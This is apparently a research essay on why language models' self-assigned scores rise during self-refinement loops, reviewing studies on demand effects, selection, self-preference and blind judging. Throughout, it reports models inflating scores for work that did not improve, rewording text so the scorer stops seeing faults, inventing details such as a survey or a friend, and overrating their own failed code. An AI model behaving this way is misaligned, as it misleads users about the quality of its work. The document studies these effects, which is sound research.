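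In the library loop, the model has strong hints that its score should rise. The user has asked for a better essay and the model has tried to write one, so a second score of 6 would mean that the attempt failed, and a 5 would mean that the model had made the essay worse. The prompts may also include an example of a rising score for the model to follow, as the acronym prompt of Madaan and colleagues did.

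A model could learn to give later drafts higher scores even without preference training. In the stories, reviews and school reports it learned from, a second draft probably gets a better mark than the first more often than not. A model that continues text plausibly would then tend to write a higher number after the words "improved version".

The argument doesn't require a model to have goals of its own. *Demand characteristics*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about the later stages of training. By then, a model has read about how developers test and reward models, so it can make a reasonable guess at what a grader is looking for. Correct guesses earn more reward, which makes guessing more common. The essay also raises the objection that this may be ordinary instruction-following or flattery under another name. It suggests testing cases where the grader's apparent wishes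 conflict with doing the task well. One such case is a revision that fails to improve a draft, because an accurate score would disappoint the user.

### A reset button that does nothing

Among studies of models, the closest to Orne's design is an experiment on self-reports in Szeider's *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026). Szeider asked four models to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With every action, the model had to rate its own state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider treats these ratings purely as outputs and does not claim that the models feel anything.

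In half of the runs in the main experiment, the models could use a tool that supposedly cleared their internal caches and reset them to a neutral state, but it only returned a message saying the reset was complete. In the other half, they had a tool that checked whether the system was working. The table shows the average change in rating from the action that used the tool to the next one.

| Model | "Reset" tool | Status check |
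|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

Overall, ratings fell by 1.17 points after a reset, although the job was still impossible. GPT-5.1's ratings had little room to fall, since they averaged only 2.08 before a reset.

The models chose when to press the button, and its description told them to use it when they noticed "elevated processing strain". They may therefore have pressed it when their ratings were unusually high and about to fall anyway. Szeider answers this worry with the status check, but that came with no such advice. Another version of the experiment gives a better answer, because the button's description didn't mention strain but pressing it still returned the original message. Ratings fell by 0.90 for Opus 4.5 and 1.61 for Gemini. Grok's fell by 0.63, hardly more than after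 a status check, and GPT-5.1's didn't fall.

Szeider also tried telling the models to ignore the tool's language and rate only whether their submissions were succeeding. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still dropped after a reset. Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison. For at least two models, the instruction to report accurately didn't remove the effect of the tool's language, so asking for an objective rating in a scoring prompt may not remove the effect of an implied request either.

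Szeider considers two explanations besides demand characteristics: anchoring, which is the influence of words or numbers already in the prompt, and a tendency to stay consistent with the decision to press the button. He also can't tell whether the reports were false or whether the description changed something inside the models that they then reported correctly, as a sugar pill can reduce real pain. The salt water raises the same question. Either way, the rating didn't show how the job was going.

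Self-scores for essays may be less fragile than a model's ratings of its own distress, because the model can check an essay score against the essay and a rubric but has nothing to check a distress rating against. The experiment shows that a treatment with no effect on the task can move a model's ratings in the expected direction, but the shift may not be the same size for essay scores.

### Naming the experiment

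Models have probably read about the classic psychology experiments and their results. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested whether models produce those results only when told which experiment they are in. In the best-known experiment, by Solomon Asch, participants say which of three lines matches a reference line after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. About a third of participants' answers go along with the group. Bose ran a text version with and without a sentence naming the experiment. He also wrote versions with invented material that models are unlikely to have seen.

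The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Framing is the tendency to prefer a sure thing when the options sound like gains and a gamble when they sound like losses. Sunk cost is the tendency to continue a failing project because one has already invested in it. Both figures are differences in percentage points.

| Effect | Textbook version: unnamed → named | Invented version: unnamed → named |
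|---|---|---|
| Conformity (% of answers) | 0 → 83.3 | 0 → 39.2 |
| Framing | 2.0 → 61.9 | 1.9 → 78.7 |
| Sunk cost | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

When the model conformed, it gave the correct line length and then overrode it to agree with the group, so the name must have changed what the model did with its judgment. A self-scoring model could likewise detect that a revision is no better and still report a higher score.

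However, two of Meta's Llama models gave almost no conforming answers with or without the name. The other effects come from gpt-oss-120B alone, and anchoring, which Bose also tested, didn't depend on the name. The name might also work as a plain instruction, with "a replication of the Asch conformity experiment" prompting the model to act like one of Asch's participants. Bose suggests giving the model the wrong name to see which experiment it follows, but he hasn't run that test.

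The unnamed condition is a problem for the demand explanation. The textbook version is one of the most famous set-ups in psychology, yet without its name it produced no conformity in any of the three models. If the structure of an experiment isn't enough of a cue, scoring an essay twice may not be enough to raise the score. The pressure would have to come from words such as "improve" or "revised", which only some scoring prompts contain.

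How the scorer is described could also matter. When the experiment was named, one sentence describing the model as warm and cooperative raised Llama 3.3 70B's conformity on the textbook version from 0.4% to 46.2%. A sentence describing the model as skeptical and independent-minded eliminated conformity in all three models.

Other evidence suggests that explicit wording matters more than hints. In *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), instructions to support or challenge a position changed models' answers much more than a statement of the user's belief did. Gemini complied most and Claude least, but every model complied to a significant degree. This resembles the difference between asking people for a favour and telling them what the researchers expect.

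*The Ethics Engine* (Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos, 2025) describes models' sensitivity to wording as "analogous but more extreme" than demand characteristics in people, though it doesn't test this comparison. It recommends asking the same question in many ways and averaging the answers, as psychologists do with questionnaires. Averaging would remove quirks of wording from a self-score, but if every version of the prompt mentions an improvement, the average will still be too high.

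### Where the analogy fails

A researcher can test whether changing a cue changes a model's score without knowing why it does. But Orne's subjects had a motive and a model may have none, so the psychology of motives is a poor guide to models. Orne thought that blatant cues could make students try especially hard to be honest, whereas naming the experiment, which is about as blatant as a cue can be, pushed gpt-oss-120B towards the expected result.

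A more serious difference is that an experimenter studying how people naturally behave doesn't want them to try to please him, whereas a user often asks for a better essay simply to get one. A model that complies while rewriting the essay can improve it, and its scores are inflated only if it complies while scoring.

It is also not entirely clear what would please the user. The scoring prompt asks for a rating against a rubric, and a user who wants to know whether the essay is ready needs an accurate one. A model trying hard to be helpful might therefore resist the hint that scores should rise. The demand explanation has to assume that the model gives more weight to the implied request for progress than to the explicit request for a rating. Szeider's results make this plausible, but it needs testing for essays.

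Giving a revised text a higher score can be sensible. If a model's revisions usually help, the fact that a text is a revision is evidence that it is good. A careful human editor who couldn't decide between a 6 and a 7 might reasonably choose the 7. This inference could make scores more accurate on average, but raising the score is a mistake when the scorer can see that nothing has changed.

Finally, it isn't clear what score a model would give without any demand. de Quidt and colleagues define a person's natural choice as the one they would make without the experimenter. A model gives a score only when somebody prompts it, and every prompt suggests something. The best available baseline is probably a prompt with only the essay and the rubric, which is what a blind judge gets.

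### What this view predicts

The clearest prediction is that the score will rise from 6 towards 8 if a researcher gives the scorer the original library essay and calls it an improved version (a placebo revision). Because the text is unchanged, ΔQ is zero, and the size of the rise directly estimates D₂ − D₁. The rise should also be larger when the wording is stronger, for instance "improved in response to your comments" rather than "revised".

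If a blind judge scores the drafts, any part of the rise that came from the request should disappear, leaving only what the judge can find in the text. This works only if the judge can't tell from the text which draft is a revision, so a revision can't open with a phrase like "This stronger version."

Reversing the request should also reverse the effect, as it does in people. De Quidt and colleagues report in their *Online Appendix* that participants in a game about giving away money gave 0.51 standard deviations more after a request to give more, and 0.38 less after a request to give less. Of the 266 people asked to give more, 180 moved in the requested direction and 7 moved the other way. To test this with a model, the researcher has to keep the text the same, because a model asked for a worse essay would probably write one, and a lower score would then prove nothing. If the scorer is told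 that the edit sacrificed quality to save space, the score should fall.

Scores should also keep rising after the text stops improving. GPT-4's perfect score for the uncorrected Yoruba translation and the late jump in style ratings for GPT-5.5's abstracts both fit this prediction. But GPT-3.5 lowered its scores for an unchanged essay in the run by Pan and colleagues, although the prompt had promised an improvement, and Claude Opus 4.5 discarded most of its own drafts in Stroganov's experiment. The request also can't explain the blind human preferences in the study by Madaan and colleagues, so it accounts for at most part of the rise there.

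## The case that the loop itself produces the rise

The library essay's score could also rise from 6 to 8 without the essay improving, even if the scoring prompt didn't hint that the score should rise. Keeping only the higher-scoring drafts could cause this, as could self-preference. The model might also miss the same faults when it scores as when it writes, so that its revisions replace faults it detects with faults it doesn't.

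### Keeping the higher score

Suppose every version of the essay deserves a 6. Each self-score has a random error that follows a bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The model revises the essay, and the loop keeps the revision only if it scores higher than the original.

The kept version's score is then the higher of two numbers, which equals their average plus half the gap between them. Their average is 6 in the long run, and two such scores differ by a mean of 1.13 points (2/√π), so the expected kept score is about 6.56. Each further revision adds another chance of getting a high score by luck.

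| Revisions tried | Expected score of the kept version | Expected number accepted | Expected score on a fresh scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.56 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 7.27 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 7.59 | 2.0 | 6 |

The first five revisions add 1.27 points, and the next five add only 0.32. Real improvement also tends to level off, so this pattern doesn't show whether better work or noise in the scores produced the rise. The gain is proportional to the noise, so halving the noise would halve the rise.

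The loop kept this version because its first scoring error was high. A fresh scoring has an independent error that is zero on average, so the expected score goes back to 6 and the gain disappears.

Selection can also hide a decline in quality. If the revision is one point worse than the original, the loop still accepts it 24% of the time. On average, the recorded score rises by 0.20 while the essay's quality falls by 0.24.

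Some loops also select at the start, by revising only work that scores low. If every essay deserves a 6, and those that score below 6 average 5.2, that group will average 6 on the second scoring even if the model returns every essay unchanged. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The papers in *LLM-REVal* had failed their first review, so regression to the mean may explain some of the roughly one-third of a point they gained. To rule it out, a researcher has to rescore the first version as well as the last.

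Stopping the loop at a good score has a similar effect. If the loop stops at a 7 or higher, an essay that deserves a 6 has a 40% chance of reaching that score within three scorings and a 97% chance within twenty.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect of selection in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type and solving school maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four new instructions, and the loop adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test questions. The loop scored answers against an answer key, so flattery and self-preference could not affect the score. Hu and Tang then tested the instructions on 600 questions that the loop had never used.

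Over 11 to 20 rounds, inflation grew by 13.6 percentage points with 16 test questions, 7.2 points with 64, and 1.7 points with 256. In runs where Hu and Tang checked every rewrite, the first one often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace.

If the versions really differ in quality, picking the highest score does some good. Let s be the standard deviation of true quality among the revisions and e the standard deviation of the scoring noise. On average, the real share of the winner's lead over the average revision is:

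real share = s² / (s² + e²)

If quality and noise vary equally, half of the lead is real. In the experiments with 16 questions, the real share was between 1% and 51%.

A lucky score can also block later improvements. If the first draft deserves a 6 but gets an 8 by chance, a revision that deserves a 7 has only a 16% chance of beating that score. Hu and Tang suspect that something like this happens in their loops, but couldn't establish whether it blocks real improvements.

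They recommend testing the first and last instructions on new questions. With 64 new questions, the average bias disappeared, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Asking the original 16 questions again wouldn't have helped much, because an instruction that suits those questions by luck would suit them again. Self-scores have the same problem if a model overrates a particular phrase every time. A fresh self-score removes only the random part of the error, and a different judge is needed to remove the rest.

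Selection can't explain rising scores in loops that keep every revision. The library loop in its simplest form makes one revision and accepts it whatever it scores, and Pan and colleagues also continued from every revision.

### Do models prefer their own writing?

A model might repeat the same error each time it scores its work, such as favoring its own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on pairs of news summaries, one written by the model being tested and the other by another model or a human. The researchers asked each model which summary was better and, separately, which one it had written.

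All three models favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4 could pick out its own 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own work, accuracy rose above 90% and the preference rose in proportion. This suggests that the models prefer a text because they recognise it, though Panickssery and colleagues note that the correlation doesn't prove this. The models were worse at recognising their work when they saw one summary at a time, as the scorer in a loop usually does. Only GPT-4 had any success, and it rarely identified a text as its own.

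A model could also prefer its own text because it is familiar, without recognizing it as its own. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a model, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity because it consists of words the model was likely to choose. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared models' verdicts with human votes on chatbot replies. When people preferred GPT-4's reply, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other reply, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. The paper uses the difference, 0.520, as its measure of bias.

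Four of the six open models that Wataoka and colleagues tested favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did, and it made little difference whether the model had written the reply itself. They couldn't get perplexity figures for the GPT models.

Later studies disagree about which explanation is better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used judges from four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) and never had a judge rate its own text. Qwen's replies were better, which mostly explains why the Qwen judge at first looked very biased and the Yi judge hardly biased at all. When different judges rated the same replies, each family's replies got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's judge. Adjusting for how predictable each reply was to the judge shrank this effect by 61%, which fits the familiarity explanation, although something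 else could make a reply both predictable and appealing.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found more support for recognition. They asked models whether programs had passed particular tests and checked the verdicts by running the code. Even among the programs that a judge found most predictable, the open models were about 1.5 times as likely to say that a failed program had passed when it was their own as when it came from an unrelated model. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that the judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't.

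### Is the preferred text better?

A strong model might prefer its own answers because they are right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on maths, factual questions and programming, where they could check which answers were correct. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and this preference was mostly justified. On maths questions where exactly one of two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the times it chose its own.

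However, when Qwen2.5-72B's own maths answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time, so a model that rarely makes mistakes can be very bad at detecting the ones it does make.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, questioned whether such choices reflect self-preference, because a model that can't solve a problem may be unable to judge anyone's answer to it. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge favoured the replacement. After they accounted for that rate, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained across 37,448 comparisons.

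The result was more striking for the kind of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to favour their own inferior summary than another model's inferior summary. This finding depends on GPT-5's ratings of which summaries were inferior. On tasks with answer keys, some self-preference remained, especially among the larger Qwen models.

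The code experiment by Pombal and colleagues found a much larger bias in a newer model, GPT-5, which was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. When the researchers compared programs about equally hard to judge, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three groups. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time overall, so the ratio compares two fairly rare mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was only 1.78, and one of the Qwen models showed no bias towards itself.

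It's also unclear whether more reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict, but Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results with the same method. In a test of simple instructions such as "no commas", Pombal and colleagues found no reduction when GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned for longer.

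### When self-preference can raise a score

A model's constant preference for its own writing cancels out of the rise, as constant flattery does. In the library loop, the model wrote both versions, so a one-point bonus for its own prose raises both the 6 and the 8. If the user had written the first draft, only the second score would include the bonus, and half of the two-point rise could come from the change of author.

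A paraphrasing experiment by Xu and colleagues shows how this might happen. They used a separate system to translate 100 Yoruba sentences into English, then asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to rewrite the translations in their own style without trying to improve them. Before the rewrite, GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the translations. Afterwards, all three models' scores were higher relative to the translations' actual quality, mainly because the rewriting had lowered that quality and the models scored the results as improvements.

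The effect can be small: in *LLM-REVal*, human-written papers gained only slightly more from revision than model-written ones.

A model revising its own first draft may still change the style somewhat. Models choose words with some randomness, and a second pass could replace odd choices with more typical ones. The revision would then be more familiar than the draft, but probably only slightly.

### Faults that the writer and the scorer both miss

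In the study by Roytburg and colleagues, roughly 90% of the apparent self-preference had nothing to do with who wrote the answer, but the judge models were still favouring wrong answers. In a self-refinement loop, where the model scores only its own work, such mistakes inflate the score whether or not the model favours its own answers.

The same model writes and scores the answers, so a gap in its knowledge will affect both jobs. Chen and colleagues found that models which solved more problems were also better judges of answers, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the subject. A model is therefore likely to judge poorly on the kinds of problem where its answers most need revision.

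These blind spots don't automatically make the score rise. Suppose the scorer starts at 10 and subtracts V points for the faults it sees, while a further H points' worth of faults escape it:

S = 10 − V

Q = 10 − V − H

Inflation then equals H. If the first library essay has V = 4 and H = 1, it scores a 6 but deserves a 5. A revision that fixes half the visible faults scores an 8 and deserves a 7, so the whole rise is real.

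Inflation grows when a revision adds hidden faults. Suppose the rubric requires evidence, and the user means facts that a reader can check, but the model treats any specific detail as evidence. It supports the thin argument with an invented survey of local parents. The scorer makes the same mistake, so it drops two points' worth of criticism and misses the two points' worth of faults that the survey adds. The score rises from 6 to 8, while the essay still deserves a 5.

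Revision tends to push the text toward faults the scorer misses, because the model revises in response to the scorer's criticisms. It can address a criticism by fixing the fault or by changing the text so that the scorer no longer detects it. The invented best friend in the essay on happiness and GPT-4's reworded mistake about diabetic mice both look like examples of the second. Keeping the highest-scoring version makes the problem worse, since it favours versions with undetected faults.

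A judge from another company may share some of the same blind spots. Pombal and colleagues looked at requirements that all twelve of their models had failed to meet, so the correct verdict was always "fail". Five judges from different companies still agreed more than chance about which failures to pass. Their agreement was 0.31 for simple instructions and 0.15 for code, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Taking a majority vote of the five greatly reduced the problem but didn't remove it, with GPT-5's ratio on code falling from 20 to about 4.

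### Ten rounds of translation

The study by Xu and colleagues is the best-known evidence that refinement can inflate self-scores. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, Llama 2, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE, all from 2024 or earlier. The models translated 100 sentences each from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, wrote 100 texts that each had to contain about 30 given words, and worked on 100 competition maths problems. The loop ran for up to ten rounds and used the keep-the-best rule.

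The first measure of bias is inflation averaged over n outputs, where xᵢ is the inflation of output i:

bias = (1/n) × Σ xᵢ

An average of zero can hide a lopsided pattern, such as many small overratings and a few large underratings. The second measure, distance skewness, compares every pair of outputs i and j:

skewness = 1 − Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ |xᵢ + xⱼ|

It is 0 if the errors are symmetric around zero and 1 if they are all the same size and in the same direction. Errors of −2 and +2 give 0, errors of +2 and +2 give 1, and errors of 0 and +4 give 0.5.

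Bias grew during refinement on all three tasks. Some of the work did get better. GPT-3.5 used every required word in about 2% of its texts at first and in about 20% by the fifth round, but its estimate of its own success rose much faster. In maths, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all became more likely to overrate their solutions as the rounds went on.

For the translations, Xu and colleagues mostly relied on BLEURT, but they also had a graduate student mark the errors in 50 Yoruba translations per model, before refinement and after ten rounds. Their scale runs from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect).

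| Model | Human score | Self-score | Reported bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.92 → −0.52 | 8.06 → 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.61 → −0.03 | 19.6 → 21.9 |
| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.92 → −0.72 | 9.62 → 17.6 |

(Gemini's average scores imply a starting bias of about 8.4, not 9.62, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

GPT-4's self-score rose by 6.4 points while the human score fell by 0.1, so by this measure the whole rise was inflation. One rater scoring 50 sentences per round could have missed a small improvement, but not one of six points. The revisions did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to another automatic metric, but they didn't reduce the errors that the score was supposed to count.

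The errors may have survived because the model failed to detect them. When Xu and colleagues replaced the model's own feedback with feedback from a tool that had access to the correct translation, quality rose. The tool identified the errors without giving the corrections. With this feedback, GPT-4 fixed the sentence about the mice in two revisions, and the human score went from −11 to −1.

An implied request to improve is a poor explanation for this inflation. The scorer received only the original sentence and the latest translation, without earlier drafts or scores. Every round used the same scoring prompt, which contained instructions to list errors and didn't describe the translation as a revision. Unlike Pan and colleagues, who studied essays, Xu and colleagues didn't vary the information given to the scorer, so their study doesn't show how much a history would have added to the inflation.

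### How much of the inflation could be selection?

The loop kept only higher-scoring translations, so luck must account for some of the rise if the scores were at all noisy. Under the bell-curve model, luck adds 1.59 standard deviations over ten revisions, so it could produce a 6.4-point rise by itself only if the noise had a standard deviation of about 4 points. Noise that large is less surprising here, where a single major error lowers the score by five points, than it would be on a ten-point essay rubric.

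Selecting the best-scoring translation could be enough to produce the rise. Suppose every translation contains three major errors, so its correct score is −15, and the scorer has a 50% chance of detecting each error. The first self-score averages −7.5. In one scoring out of eight, the scorer misses all three errors and gives a perfect 0. After ten revisions that leave the errors in place, there have been eleven scorings, and the best score averages about −1.2. GPT-4's actual self-scores rose from −6.9 to −0.5, while the human scores stayed at about −15.

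The match doesn't show that this is what happened. The invented scorer makes a new guess each time, but a real model probably misses some of the same errors every time, especially when successive versions are nearly identical. That would reduce the effect of luck.

Xu and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to isolating selection. They had each of three open models produce several translations of every Yoruba sentence and pick the one it scored highest. Nobody asked for an improvement, and the models didn't revise anything.

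| Translations to choose from | DeepSeekMoE bias | Mixtral bias | Llama 2 7B bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 20.7 |
| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

Ten rounds of refinement produce eleven versions, a number between the rows for 8 and 16. By that point, bias had grown by about 2 to 3 points for DeepSeekMoE, 1 to 5 for Mixtral and 11 to 12 for Llama 2. GPT-4's bias grew by 6.5 in the refinement loop. Selection can therefore produce inflation of this size without any revision, though the models differ and the quality estimates come from BLEURT instead of a human.

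The extra bias in this experiment could come from random scoring errors or from translations that the model would overrate every time. Xu and colleagues don't report an independent rescoring of the translations their loops kept. If GPT-4 had scored its final translations again with the same prompt, any average drop from −0.52 would have measured the part of the rise that came from random scoring errors.

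## Do judges who do not know the history see the improvement?

If the library essay really improved, a blind judge should also prefer the revision. But a blind copy of the model and a blind human can disagree, because the copy has the same preferences and is missing the same information as the model. The table shows what each judge should find if a single cause produced the whole rise in self-scores.

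| Cause of the rise | Blind copy of the model | Blind human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Real gains | higher score | higher score |
| Implied request | no rise | no rise |
| Lucky scores that the loop kept | no rise | no rise |
| Preference for its own writing, after a human first draft | higher score | no rise |
| New faults that the model can't see | higher score | no rise |

### The college essays

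Pan and colleagues used both kinds of blind judge. They started with 23 personal essays from 2019 or earlier, which people almost certainly wrote without a model's help. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each revised every essay five times under each of four settings, for a total of 460 revisions per model. The human raters were native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. They used the same rubric as the models, which covered style, depth, details, conventions (grammar, punctuation and editing) and an overall score.

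With GPT-3.5, the informed judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The informed judge's scores then rose well above the human raters' and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Scores from the blind copy of GPT-3.5 stayed close to the human scores. Only the informed judge saw the earlier dialogue, so its extra points must have come from seeing that dialogue.

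The human raters saw some improvement. Their scores for conventions kept rising, as the model's did. Their scores for style, depth and details levelled off after the first revision or fell in the last few rounds. GPT-3.5 seems to have proofread decently and made some early gains elsewhere, but the judge that knew the history kept raising its scores after those gains had stopped.

In one GPT-3.5 run, the judge's score for details rose from 5 to 8 after a revision that mostly reworded the sentences. A student describes forming a choral speaking team and finding that hardly anybody came to practice. The judge wrote that the details in the original "lack vivid sensory descriptions." The revision kept the same events, but muddy water that had clung to the student's pants now splashed onto them, and an aching head became a throbbing headache. The judge then praised the "vivid sensory descriptions."

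The gap was smaller with GPT-4. Its informed judge gave the middle revisions higher scores than the human raters did, but the human scores then rose too. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may inflate their scores less, though two models are too few to establish a trend. The human ratings for GPT-4 are also limited, because a rater who saw only one version of the essay about happiness could judge how well it read but couldn't know that the model had made up the lonely semester and the friend called Lisa.

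### What caused the gap?

Selection can't explain the results for GPT-3.5, because the loop continued from every revision. Self-preference doesn't explain them well either. The first revision replaced a student's prose with the model's, so a model that favoured its own writing should have raised its score then, even without the history. But the blind copy's scores stayed near the human ones. This also counts against the explanation that GPT-3.5 can never detect certain faults, since the blind copy would have missed them too.

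The remaining explanation is a cue in the history, probably the record of earlier drafts, comments and scores. The user's promise to improve the essay probably wasn't the cue, because it is in the judge's standing instructions, which the blind judge also received.

If so, a judge that sees more of this record should inflate its scores more. When the author and the judge both saw one earlier round, the informed judge's scores rose clearly above the human ones, and when both saw three, the gap was larger. But when one saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant, even if the judge saw more. This doesn't fit a simple demand account, because a judge with three earlier rounds in its prompt gets the same kind of cue whatever the author saw.

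Pan and colleagues suggest another explanation. When the author and the judge are the same model and have the same dialogue in their prompts, they may misread the rubric in the same way. The author would then write text that the judge overrates, and a judge without the dialogue would not make the same mistake. This explanation fits all of the GPT-3.5 results, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other effects of the history.

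A more complicated demand account could also explain the results. The author's history affects what it writes, and perhaps the judge raises its score only when a revision looks like an answer to its comments. The evidence against the simple account isn't very strong either. With 23 essays per setting, a test could easily miss a real gap, and finding a significant gap in one setting but not in another doesn't prove that the two settings differ.

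### When blind model judges are too easy to please

GPT-3.5's blind scores stayed close to human ones, but other model judges may be less reliable. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-5.5 reworded research papers, and several models rated them before and after. Presenting the evidence more positively raised the average rating of papers that had started at 3. The new average was 5.09 with a Gemini 3.5 model as the judge, 3.80 with GPT-5.5 and 3.14 with Claude Sonnet 5.

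Some of this could be regression to the mean, since these papers all started with low ratings. But with the negative rewording, the Gemini model's average was 4.00, so the choice of wording changed that judge's average by about a point. The wording made no difference to Sonnet 5's ratings.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared untested rewrites of research ideas with the originals, which their authors had carried out. A judge that read only the final text preferred the rewrite in 10 of 26 pairs, and giving it a search tool didn't prevent this. A blind judge can therefore prefer a revision because it sounds better, so a blind model's approval is weaker evidence of improvement than an answer key or a test.

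Better evidence comes from revisions that do more than change the text. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had an AI system revise 30 machine learning papers, 25 of which a conference had rejected. Over five rounds, the system could edit the code, run new experiments and rewrite the paper. A separate AI reviewer scored each version without seeing earlier drafts, reviews or scores.

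The scores rose steadily when the reviewer's comments guided the revisions. They rose much less when the system had the same tools but only a fixed instruction to review its own work. Because the reviewer both guided and scored the work, Vats and colleagues also had Stanford Reviewer, an outside AI system that gave the author no feedback, score the reviewer-guided condition, but not the self-revision condition. Its scores showed the same upward trend.

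Both judges are models and imperfect substitutes for human reviewers. On a set of 650 papers, the correlation with average human ratings was 0.57 for the main reviewer and 0.51 for Stanford Reviewer. The gains are more believable, though, because the system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution but only 2 of 18 in the underlying idea. Polished wording alone would be less likely to produce this difference, since it could make an idea sound more novel as easily as it could make an experiment sound more thorough.

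### Questions with an answer key

Scoring against an answer key is the strictest blind test, because an answer's wording can't affect the score. The best-known results come from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked each model to answer a question, review its answer and answer again. In one version, the model received no outside help. In the other, the researchers used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with up to two rounds of correction.

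| Model | Questions | First answer | No outside help | Answer key stops the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School maths | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Linked facts | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4 | School maths | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | Linked facts | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

Without outside help, accuracy fell in every row. With the key, the model never changes a correct answer, so accuracy can't fall. In the earlier formula for ΔQ, this means that h, the share of right answers changed to wrong ones, is zero.

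Even guessing would look like self-correction under this rule. The common-sense questions have five options. If GPT-3.5 had replaced each rejected answer with a random untried option, it would have reached about 88% after two rounds, close to its actual 89.7%. Studies that use an answer key in this way show the value of the key more than the model's ability to find its own mistakes.

The wording of the request also affects accuracy. One of the prompts was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which implies that there are problems to find. Huang and colleagues tried three other prompts on GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. When they asked it to decide whether its answer was correct and, if not, to find the problems, its accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 84.0% to 74.5% after one round. When they asked it to verify the answer and explain, accuracy fell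 only to 81.5%. Each figure comes from 200 questions.

Zhang found a similar pattern in 11 newer open models. All five revision prompts in that experiment lowered average accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions, and the neutral prompt lowered it least. With more forceful instructions to switch answers, the models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An implied request can therefore make the work worse by pushing the model to change something that was already right, while the same request might raise the self-score.

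Huang and colleagues also found a problem with one of the largest gains in Self-Refine, where the task was to write sentences containing 20 to 30 given words. The original prompt didn't make clear that the model had to use all of the words, but the feedback prompt included a question about which were missing. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 used 81.8% of the words on its first attempt, more than the 61.1% it reached after self-correction with the original prompts. Self-correction then lowered the 81.8% to 75.1%. Revision did improve the results in the original experiment, but much of the gain probably came from telling the model what the user wanted.

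### Newer models

Results from 2026 are more favourable to self-correction on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models without outside feedback. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values can be hard to find, but checking them only requires putting them into the formula. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after self-correction on this task and on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on difficult reasoning and one on expert knowledge.

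| Model | Logical formulas | Difficult reasoning | Expert knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
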